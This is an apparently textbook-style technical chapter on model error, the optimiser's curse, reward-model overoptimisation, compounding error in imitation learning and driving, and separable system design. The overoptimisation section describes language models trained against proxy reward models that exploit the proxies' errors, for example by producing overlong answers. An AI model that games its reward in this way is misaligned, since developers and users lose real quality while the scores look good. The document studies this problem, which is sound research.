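Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, when each step's reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the previous step's. Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be the total that the learned model predicts, and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward in one step. Then

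$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{model}}}+2\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{policy}}}\Big)$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ bounds the average divergence between the true and predicted next states, under the policy that collected the data. $\varepsilon_{\text{policy}}$ bounds the divergence between the new policy and the old one in every state.

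With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total, so the bound is informative only if it is below 100. The model's part of the bound is about $14{,}000\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{model}}}$, which falls below 100 only if $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is below 0.00005. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in this part reflects errors that build up from step to step. The condition on the policy is harder to meet in practice. A low average model error is enough only if the planner stays close to the old behaviour in every state, but planning is usually meant to improve on that behaviour.

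Wei and colleagues sorted 46 papers that propose remedies into four families. One of these families, distribution correction, keeps the usual likelihood objective but gives more weight to data that resemble what the current policy does. One of the surveyed papers found that a model trained equally on all past data was least accurate on the most recent data, which matter most for the current policy. The weights have to change as the policy changes, and estimating them adds further error.

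Value-equivalence methods drop the requirement to predict the next state. The model only has to predict a state of the right value, so its loss is a squared difference of values,

$$\Big(V(s')-\mathbb E_{s''\sim \hat M(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V(s'')\big]\Big)^2$$

where $\hat M$ is the learned model. A small model can then ignore everything that does not affect the reward. The catch is that nobody knows the true $V$, so these methods must use an estimate or guard against the worst case.

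Control-as-inference derives the objectives of the model and the planner from a single probabilistic formula. In an early version, the formula favoured models that predicted good states too often. It was also an upper bound on the quantity that mattered, so raising it did not ensure a better policy. A later version used a lower bound instead. Differentiable planning goes further and trains the model and the planner on the task's reward by backpropagating through the planner.

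Most of the results in Wei and colleagues' survey come from simulated benchmarks, where many of the methods beat models trained on likelihood alone. They also cite work in which extra model accuracy improved performance less and less. They see the same pattern in automated driving, where a model that predicts other vehicles' movements can pass its own tests and still fail once engineers connect it to the controller.

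### Selection favours overestimates

The option worth −10 needed one very large error to be chosen. Small errors also matter, because choosing the highest estimate favours options whose errors are positive. If ten equally good options have estimates with independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is too high by 1.54 on average, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own. Decision analysts call this overestimate the optimiser's curse.

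The overestimate grows slowly with the number of options. Let $Z$ be the largest of $N$ such errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any $t>0$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb E[Z]}\ \le\ \mathbb E\big[e^{tZ}\big]\ \le\ N e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

since $e^{tZ}$ is at most the sum of the corresponding terms for all $N$ errors. Taking logarithms, dividing by $t$ and choosing the best $t$ gives $\mathbb E[Z]\le\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. With $\sigma=1$, the actual average is about 2.5 for 100 options and 3.2 for 1,000.

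If the options are equally good, the curse causes disappointment but no regret. Regret appears once some estimates are less certain than others. Suppose the ten uncertain options are worth 0, and the system also has an eleventh option that it knows is worth exactly 1. The chance that at least one of the ten has an estimate above 1 is $1-0.841^{10}$, or 82%, so the system usually passes over the only good option. With 100 uncertain options it almost always does. A planner searching a learned model has the same problem when the model is accurate on familiar paths and erratic elsewhere. A system tuned against simulated people can likewise favour behaviour that works only on the simulation.

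How much of a high score is real depends on the errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive a formula for a score $\hat X=X+Z$ made up of a true value $X$ and an independent error $Z$, both normal. If both have mean zero, an option with score $\hat x$ has expected true value

$$\mathbb E[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\hat x\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

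If true values and errors have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. The expected true value still rises with the score, so stricter selection always helps under these assumptions.

Rare large errors can lead a system to bad decisions even when its average error is low. Suppose the options' true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the estimates are exact except that one option in 1,000, chosen at random, is rated 10 points too high. The mean absolute error is only 0.01.

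| Number of options | True value of the winner, exact estimates | True value of the winner, rare errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.50 |

When the system considers 100 options, usually none has an inflated score, and it finds a very good one. When it considers 10,000, about ten have inflated scores, and it picks the highest-scoring of those ten. The system would therefore do better with 100 options than with 10,000.

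The gain can disappear if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors become rarer only slowly. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$. An error above 10 then occurs once in 1,000 options, while a true value above 10 has a probability of less than $10^{-22}$. A score that high is almost certainly due to a large error, and as selection becomes stricter, the winner's expected true value falls back to that of an option picked at random. It can fall below that only if errors depend on true values, so that the overestimated options also tend to be bad.

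### Overoptimisation of reward models

Chatbot developers use a reward model, a learned component that scores answers, in place of human judges. It learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, or have the system generate $n$ answers and show the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-$n$. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured this effect for reward models in 2022.

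Human judgements were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, played the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and most of these labels served to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, although the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the original language model, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

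$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between methods and reward models. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the original model's level of zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

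Normally distributed, independent errors cannot produce a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may reward length itself, and optimisation will then produce answers far longer than anyone wants.

Larger reward models and more data both raised the peak. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Reward models with the same loss on held-out data seemed about equally robust, whatever their size, though Gao and colleagues call this evidence weak. So average error is informative about robustness, but it does not show where the peak lies. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what human judges mark as better and what people want.

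Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

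Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$, and ask how much any system could gain from $M$ comparisons if its divergence from the original model is at most $K$. If a fraction $p$ of all answers is suitable for a given prompt, the gain $\Delta$ satisfies

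$$\Delta\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The logarithm arises for the same reason as in the optimiser's curse. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and no system can do better than picking the best of those that suit the prompt. More data therefore improves the result very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises its square root by only 41%. The formula also suggests increasing $K$ in proportion to $\log(pM)$, since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

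Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels and best-of-$n$, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ fit that proxy almost equally well, at 99.0%, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit the larger proxies better. The assumption that rewards are independent is also strong, because a real reward model generalizes from one answer to similar ones.

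Each of these peaks was found by measuring the gold reward, which a developer does not have. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes this problem central to its case for limiting the optimisation of general-purpose AI. It argues that training never fully achieves its objective, that the objective never fully captures the intention, and that without a mathematical description of the gap nobody can say in advance when further optimisation becomes harmful. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for reward models of different sizes, but only from curves they had fitted to gold scores. The paper's argument is weaker where it treats harm under strong optimisation as the plausible default. An unknown gap is not necessarily a harmful one, and periodic checks against human judgement can reveal a decline after it begins, which helps at least where the damage is reversible.

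### Penalties, ensembles and fresh data

A common precaution is to penalise or cap the divergence $K$ from the original model. This can work because, if true rewards are normally distributed under the original model, the derivation of Aouad and colleagues' bound limits losses as well as gains to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. In the example with 1,000 options, a model that starts by choosing at random must diverge by 6.9 to always take the bad option. A cap of 0.1 would keep the probability of taking it below 4%.

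The cap assumes that the original behaviour is acceptable and that disasters are very rare under it, and it also limits improvements. A penalty that the system can offset with a higher score gives even weaker protection if errors have heavy tails. Suppose one answer in a billion is scored 1,000 points too high. A language model that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by 10 at a divergence of only 0.15, while the quality of its answers hardly changes. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping in their experiments. It did not improve the gold score available at a given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

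Another approach is to penalise uncertainty directly. Suppose that, for every option, the system has a margin $u(a)$ that is at least as large as the error of its estimate. If it takes the option with the highest $\hat V(a)-u(a)$, then

$$V(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat V(\hat a)-u(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat V(a^*)-u(a^*)\ \ge\ V(a^*)-2u(a^*)$$

The regret is at most $2u(a^*)$, so the estimate needs to be accurate only for the best option. Errors for other options can be large, provided their margins are at least as large. This pessimism suits systems that must learn from a fixed set of past data, and Wei and colleagues describe such penalties as a standard way to stop a policy from exploiting a fixed dynamics model. The guarantee fails if an error exceeds its margin, as it would if the system gave the option worth −10 a small margin. The method also needs data about good options, because the bound is too loose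 to be useful when $u(a^*)$ is large.

Ensembles are a practical way to estimate such margins. Engineers train several models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty, or average their predictions. With four models whose errors are independent, averaging halves the standard deviation, and the overestimate for ten equal options drops from 1.54 to 0.77. But models that learn from the same data tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, the overestimate with four models is 1.22, and adding more models cannot bring it below 1.09. Nor does disagreement among the models reveal errors they all share. Aouad and colleagues cite ensembles among the methods that reduce overoptimisation, including a study whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" it.

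Fresh data correct the errors that selection has found. Developers can collect new judgements on the optimised model's own answers, retrain the reward model, and continue. Gao and colleagues calculate what this would bring for reinforcement learning. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, the final gold score is

$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

which is higher than the score from a single round by $\beta d\log k$. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and it must break down when the rounds become very short. It also leaves the loss from ordinary noise, which $\alpha$ reflects, as it was.

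To collect fresh data, the system must act on the mistaken estimate at least once. In the example with 1,000 options, it would lose 11 on its first choice and could then correct the estimate. That loss may be acceptable for a recommendation, but not for an irreversible decision.

New data also correct overestimates more readily than underestimates, because a system does not try an option that looks bad. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, compared agents in a maze containing lava. When harmless lava became harmful, Dreamer, an agent that learns its behaviour inside a learned model of the world, adapted fully. When harmful lava became harmless and opened a shortcut, Dreamer never found the shortcut. It probably avoided the lava because its model still predicted harm, and so never gathered the data that would have corrected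 the prediction.

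## How small errors accumulate over steps and along a chain

A small chance of error at each step can become a large chance of failure over a long task. If a task has $n$ steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, that is about 60% for 50 steps and 37% for 100. The steps can be successive actions of one model or the outputs of different components, such as the detector, language model and ranker in the captioning system.

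Setting $p^H=s$ gives the number of steps $H$ at which the success rate has fallen to $s$:

$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success rate of one half, the feasible task length $H$ is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of single steps can understate progress. The gain of 0.9 percentage points, which looks negligible on such a test, makes the feasible task ten times longer.

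### Shared errors, checks and recovery

Failures are rarely independent. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, the probability that all of them succeed is at least $1-n(1-p)$ and at most $p$, however the failures are related. For 50 steps at 99%, the probability is 50% if no task ever contains two failures and 99% if all the failures occur on the same tasks. Independent failures would give about 60%, which is close to the worst case.

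Real tasks often differ in difficulty, which makes failures cluster. If half of all tasks have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half 1.9%, the average is still 1%, but 53% of 100-step tasks succeed, compared with 37% when every task has a 1% rate.

Checks help more. If a checker catches 90% of failed steps and the system repeats those steps until they pass, the error rate per step drops from 1% to about 0.1%, and 90% of 100-step tasks succeed. But a checker may share the system's blind spots. If it cannot detect half of the errors and catches 90% of the rest, only 57% of the tasks succeed.

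An error does not have to end the task if the system can recover. A car that has a 1% chance of leaving its course at each step, and can never return, spends an average of 37 of its first 100 steps off course. If it has a 20% chance of returning at each step, the average falls below 5.

For numerical outputs, the question is whether each step enlarges or shrinks the error it receives. If every step multiplies the incoming error by $L$ and adds $\delta$ of its own, the error after $n$ steps is

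$$\delta\,(1+L+\dots+L^{n-1})=\delta\,\frac{L^n-1}{L-1}$$

After 50 steps this is just under $10\delta$ for $L=0.9$, and more than $1{,}100\,\delta$ for $L=1.1$. Two chains whose components are equally accurate on clean inputs can therefore differ by a factor of about a hundred in accumulated error.

### Why imitation can do worse

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions, but the recordings contain few of the situations that the expert avoids. A policy that copies a careful driver almost perfectly may still drift towards the kerb. The camera images there look unlike anything in its training data, so its next action may take it further off course.

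Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting regret bound grows with the square of the task's length. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy $\pi$ differs from the expert $\pi^*$, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps. Then

$$J(\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

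The policy departs from the expert's behaviour at some point with probability at most $T\varepsilon$. After that, its error rate on the expert's states no longer bounds its errors, and it may incur the full cost of 1 at each of up to $T$ remaining steps.

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, the bound allows an extra cost of 10, out of a possible total of 100. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the extra cost would be $\varepsilon T=0.1$. Doubling the length of the task doubles this second figure but quadruples the one from the bound.

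Some problems do behave as this worst-case bound describes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite the example of a model that predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one, which is always correct during training but is the model's own prediction in use. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $T$, their formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes, 47 times as many as if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes.

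### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which collects training data in the states that the policy itself reaches. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The current policy performs the task, mistakes included, while the system records the states it reaches.
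3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
4. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and a new policy learns from the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a number of rounds, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

Early policies may reach states that a better policy would never reach. A variant of DAgger therefore lets the expert take some of the actions at first, and fewer in each later round.

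The guarantee depends on how much one mistake can cost. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let $\varepsilon$ now be the policy's error rate on the states it reaches itself. Imagine replacing the expert with the policy one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most $u$ when the two actions differ, so all $T$ of them add at most $uT\varepsilon$. With enough rounds and data, and a suitable loss, DAgger finds a policy with

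$$J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N+\text{constant}$$

where $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy in the class could achieve on the states reached in the $N$ rounds.

The bound therefore returns to order $\varepsilon T$ if $u$ does not increase with the length of the task. This holds when the expert can get back on course within a few steps of any mistake. On a cliff road, one wrong turn of the wheel may cause failure at every remaining step, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is no better than before. The policy must also be able to copy the expert in the states it reaches, which may be harder than copying normal driving. Training requires letting an unfinished policy make mistakes, so developers of driving systems usually do it in simulation.

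### Recorded data and actual driving

Developers can test a driving model in two ways. An open-loop test compares its outputs with recordings of a good driver. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, so each action changes what its cameras capture next.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer in CARLA, a driving simulator, while an expert program controlled the speed. They compared each model's steering errors with the share of trips it completed in an unfamiliar town. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, used 82 model variants and longer, busier CARLA routes. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected other researchers' published results for methods tested both open-loop and closed-loop. The last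 two studies used a driving score that combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation.

| Study | Models | Measure on recorded data | Correlation with closed-loop driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | Better half of 45 | Squared steering error, front camera | 0.39 |
| | | Same, with disturbances added to the steering | 0.54 |
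| | | Squared steering error, three cameras | 0.77 |
| Aich and colleagues | 82 | Wrong general direction | 0.22 |
| | | Error large relative to the correct action | 0.56 |
| | | Error weighted by the model's uncertainty | 0.69 |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 | Distance from the recorded path | 0.36 |
| | 8 | NAVSIM score | 0.90 |

The 2018 results fit the theory of compounding error. Cameras that point 30 degrees to either side record roughly what a car would see after turning away from its path, so errors on their images partly measure whether a model can recover. Two of the models had similar average errors, yet one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The model that crashed had made a brief, large mistake in a turn, which the average did not show. Codevilla and colleagues also expected a steady bias to one side to do more harm than random errors that cancel out. But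 adding up errors over successive moments did not predict success any better.

The direction measure correlated at 0.65 with success in 2018, but at only 0.22 with the driving score on the harder routes. Aich and colleagues improved on it by giving more weight to situations where the model is uncertain, meaning that its predictions vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off. Using an ensemble to estimate the uncertainty raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.80. The advantage was less clear outside the simulator. On long outdoor routes with a small radio-controlled car, the unweighted error in the car's actions tracked the driving score better than the weighted error.

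NAVSIM checks whether the car would collide, leave the road or make too little progress in the next four seconds of the plan, rather than how far the plan is from the human driver's path. Its high correlation suggests that much of the gap comes from a poor choice of error measure. However, eight methods is a small sample, and a correlation of 0.36 among seven does not rule out a real relationship. SafeDrive was a notable exception in the NAVSIM ranking. It was the best of the eight at avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution. Driving slightly too slowly has little effect over four seconds, but on a long route the car may miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time.

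Waymo found that within a single family of models, failures in closed-loop driving fall predictably as the open-loop loss falls. This relationship does not hold between families, so recorded data is more informative for a developer enlarging one design than for one choosing between designs.

Compounding error only partly explains these gaps. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that open-loop measures often penalise a safe manoeuvre that differs from the recorded one, and that other road users in a recording typically do not react. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites research attributing the gap to both objective mismatch and shifted inputs.

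Training experiments are better evidence about compounding error because they change the states a model learns from. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied DAgger to openpilot, a driver-assistance model that can keep its lane and follow a car but cannot turn at junctions. They replaced the expert with a program that had access to the map. From states the model reached, the program calculated a path back to the route within two to three seconds. It gave no target if the return would have been too abrupt or passed too close to an obstacle, so the training examples were limited to those that met the theoretical condition that the expert can recover.

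The test used 433 simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives, in which a model scores zero if it crashes or leaves the route. The original model scored zero in 247 scenes, a version trained only on recordings of human driving did so in 91, and the final model did so in about 35. Training on recordings accounted for most of the improvement, presumably because the original model had never learned to follow a route. The recovery examples accounted for most of the rest, since without them the model did almost as poorly as the version trained only on recordings.

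The final model's average score was 0.907 out of 1. DrivoR scored 0.349, even though its NAVSIM score of 93.7 was the highest in the comparison and the final model's was 88.5. This gap overstates the value of DAgger, because the final model had trained in the same simulator, on other scenes, and DrivoR had not. In HUGSIM, a simulator that neither had trained in, the final model scored 0.460 and DrivoR scored 0.322. WA-JEPA, which like DrivoR had no closed-loop training, scored 0.461 there.

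Open-loop training can also make a model worse. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measured the share of difficult encounters that driving models got through safely. After open-loop training, this share rose from 15% to 43% for ReCogDrive but fell from 60% to 23% for AutoVLA. Two rounds of closed-loop training then raised the shares to 86% and 79%. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports a smaller gain of 5.3 points in driving score for SimLingo, whose driving had included near-collisions more often than its training data did.

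### Long tasks for language models

A language model working through a long task also acts on its own earlier outputs, which stay in its context (the text it receives as input). Sinha and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each of several common words. At every turn, it gets one word, looks up the word's number and adds it to a running total.

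All but the smallest models in the main experiment were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If accuracy were constant, this would require an error rate of at least 4.5% per turn, far above the rate on the first turn. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, so $p^n$ with the initial $p$ greatly overestimated the chance of a run without mistakes.

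The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect, so length alone did them little harm. As the share of errors rose, their accuracy fell. Because the researchers had inserted the errors, this is good evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones. They suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will continue a text full of errors with more errors. Larger models coped better with long contexts but remained just as susceptible to the effect of earlier errors.

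The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to previous answers. Deleting old turns from the context also helped models without such training, but asking them to check their own answers solved the problem only partly.

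In a separate test, each model received many words at once and had to give the correct total at least 80% of the time. GPT-5, released in 2025, met this threshold with up to 2,176 words, and Claude 4 Sonnet with up to 432. If errors were independent and equally likely at each word, these limits would imply about one error in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Both models' accuracy would round to 100% on an ordinary single-step test, yet GPT-5 could handle a task five times as long.

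Adding numbers is much simpler than most work people give AI agents, but Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes also led to later ones in more realistic agent benchmarks, including simulated online shopping. In these tasks, an agent may have several correct ways to proceed and may be able to undo a mistake. Because the study's main measure counts a run as failed after a single error, it underestimates agents that notice and correct their mistakes.

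## When a system can be divided into separately optimised parts

For a few kinds of system, engineers can prove that optimising each part separately produces the best possible whole. Most systems of learned components do not meet the conditions of these proofs, which helps to explain why separate training can go wrong.

### Estimation and control

An autopilot has to keep a ship on course using noisy measurements of its position. Let $x$ be the ship's distance from its course and $u$ the correction. Suppose that making the correction costs $ru^2$ and the distance that remains costs $(x+u)^2$. From the measurements so far, an estimator calculates the mean $\hat x$ and the variance $P$ of the possible values of $x$. The expected cost is then

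$$(\hat x+u)^2+ru^2+P$$

The correction cannot change $P$, so the best choice is $u=-\hat x/(1+r)$, the same as if $\hat x$ were the true distance. Each unit of $P$ adds $1/(1+r)$ to the average cost over all measurements, so a more accurate estimator always lowers that average. Mean squared error is therefore an ideal local objective for the estimator. One team can minimise it without knowing $r$, while another designs the controller without knowing how good the sensors are.

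This separation principle also holds over many steps if the problem is linear, quadratic and Gaussian (LQG), meaning that the next state and the measurements are linear functions of the current state and action, plus Gaussian noise, and the cost is quadratic. The action also must not affect the accuracy of later measurements. A robot that can turn its camera violates this condition, because it may be worth turning the camera for the information this brings. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, pointed out a further condition. Engineers had established the optimality of linear control only for a single controller that makes every decision and remembers everything.

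### What a single estimate leaves out

In the LQG case, the estimator can pass on $\hat x$ and discard $P$ without making control worse. With other objectives, the discarded uncertainty may matter more than the estimate. Suppose braking incurs a loss of 1 and hitting a pedestrian a loss of 1,000. The planner should brake whenever the chance of a pedestrian ahead is above 0.1%. A detector that reports only the more likely answer has the lowest possible error rate, but it reports "no pedestrian" when the chance is 10%. The car then drives on, with an expected loss of 100 instead of 1. Improving the planner would not help, because the detector has already discarded the probability.

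Uncertainty also matters when a component combines several estimates. If a radar measures an obstacle's distance as 10 metres and a camera measures it as 20, a component that receives only these numbers can do little better than average them, which gives 15. If the errors are independent and the component also receives their variances, 1 for the radar and 9 for the camera, it can give the radar nine times the weight. The estimate becomes 11 metres, and its error variance falls from 2.5 to 0.9.

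The general concept is a sufficient statistic, which *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* describes as a compressed measurement that still permits optimal decisions. For the autopilot this is the mean, and for the braking decision it is the probability of a pedestrian. Whether a statistic is sufficient depends on the decision, so a component with unknown users has to pass on more information.

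For words and images, it is hard to say what information would be sufficient for one component to pass to the next. Suppose the detector in the captioning system cannot tell whether an animal is a cat or a dog. If it passes on both words with a score of 0.5, it leaves out that only one animal is present, and the language model may write about a cat and a dog. Reporting a probability for every combination of words would avoid this, but 100 possible words have $2^{100}$ combinations. The downstream component must also use the uncertainty it receives. The rest of the captioning system received the word "blender" with a low score, but still included it in the caption.

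### Compression and transmission

Claude Shannon proved a similar separation for communication. A source code compresses data by removing redundancy, and a channel code adds redundancy so the receiver can correct transmission errors. *Source and Channel Coding for Correlated Sources Over Multiuser Channels* (2008) summarises his theorem that reliable transmission is possible if and only if the source code's minimum rate is below the channel's capacity, and that engineers lose nothing by designing the two codes independently.

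For example, if a sensor produces 1,000 independent binary readings, of which 5% are ones, a source code can compress them to about 286 bits. If a radio link flips 11% of the bits it carries, each transmission can convey at most half a bit of information, so about 573 transmissions are enough. The designer of the compressor does not need to know about the radio, and one network can carry music, photographs and text.

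The theorem assumes that the statistics of the source and the channel do not change over time, and it allows unlimited delay and computation, which a live telephone call does not have. It also assumes one sender and one receiver. Separate design can fail when two sensors transmit at once and the receiver gets only the sum of their bits. For example, the pair of readings might always be (0,0), (0,1) or (1,1), with equal probability. If the sensors transmit their raw readings, the sums 0, 1 and 2 identify the pair without error, so each transmission delivers $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits of information. Separate design would first remove the correlation between the readings by compressing them into independent streams, but with independent inputs this channel can carry at most 1.5 bits per transmission.

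*Optimality and Approximate Optimality of Source-Channel Separation in Networks* (2010) identifies two broad cases in which separation remains optimal in a network. In the first, the links do not interfere with each other, though the sources may be correlated. In the second, the sources are independent and each has a single destination, though the links may interfere. Neither case covers the two sensors, because their readings are correlated and their transmissions interfere.

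### Prices for shared resources

Memory, computing time and network capacity can couple components that otherwise have nothing to do with each other. Suppose two parts share 10 units of a resource. The first produces $4\sqrt x$ from $x$ units and the second produces $2\sqrt y$ from $y$ units. Instead of choosing the division directly, a coordinator can charge a price $\lambda$ per unit and let each part maximise its own output minus its payment:

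$$\max_x\ 4\sqrt x-\lambda x\ \Rightarrow\ x=\frac{4}{\lambda^2}\qquad\qquad \max_y\ 2\sqrt y-\lambda y\ \Rightarrow\ y=\frac{1}{\lambda^2}$$

Total demand is $5/\lambda^2$, which equals 10 when $\lambda$ is about 0.707. The first part then takes 8 units and the second takes 2, and together they produce 14.14. An equal split would produce 13.42.

At a price of $\lambda$ per unit, neither part could increase its output minus its payment by taking a different amount. The two payments add up to $10\lambda$ however the 10 units are divided, so no other division can have a higher total output.

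Engineers call this method dual decomposition. The coordinator does not need to know either production function, because it can find the price by raising it when demand exceeds supply and lowering it otherwise:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\lambda+\alpha\,(x+y-10)$$

With $\alpha=0.02$ and a starting price of 1, the price moves to 0.90, 0.82, 0.77 and 0.74, and approaches 0.707. With $\alpha$ above about 0.07, it overshoots and does not settle. In slides for a Stanford optimisation course, Boyd applies the method to network traffic, where each flow's price is the sum of the prices along its route. Palomar describes TCP, which controls congestion on the internet, as an approximate version of such a scheme.

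The method suits problems where the objective is a sum of separate terms and only the constraints couple the parts, as Boyd explains in a lecture. A price that balances supply and demand must also exist, and diminishing returns ensure that it does. If both parts instead had increasing returns and produced $x^2$ and $y^2$, the best choice for each would be all 10 units at any price below 10 and none at any price above it. At a price of exactly 10, each part would do equally well with everything or nothing, so the price would not determine which part should get the resource. Giving all of it to one part would produce 100, while an equal split would produce 50. More generally, Davenport and Romberg state in their course notes that optimal prices lead to the optimal choices if those prices leave only one best choice, as they do when the function to be minimised is strictly convex.

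When two parts depend on a common variable, each can have its own copy, and prices can make the copies agree. Boyd interprets the copies as the amounts of a resource that one unit generates and the other consumes. In a system of learned components, however, the common variable may be a sentence that one model writes and another reads, and it is not obvious what a price per unit would mean for a sentence.

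### Component-wise optima

Even if every part has the right objective, changing one part at a time may not lead to the best system. Suppose two parts exchange data in format A or format B, and the system's output depends on their choices as follows:

| | Second part uses A | Second part uses B |
|---|---|---|
| First part uses A | 1 | 0 |
| First part uses B | 0 | 2 |

If both parts use A, changing either one alone reduces the output from 1 to 0. This configuration is a component-wise optimum, meaning that no change to a single component can improve it, although a joint change might. Two teams, each in charge of one part, would stay with A indefinitely if they tested each update against the whole system and kept only those that helped. One team in charge of both parts could change both at once and double the output.

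A component-wise optimum is always a joint optimum if the system's loss is convex and differentiable in all the parts' settings together. At a component-wise optimum, the loss has zero slope in each part's direction. Because the loss is differentiable, its slope in any combined direction is a sum of these slopes, so it is also zero. A convex function with zero slope in every direction is at its minimum.

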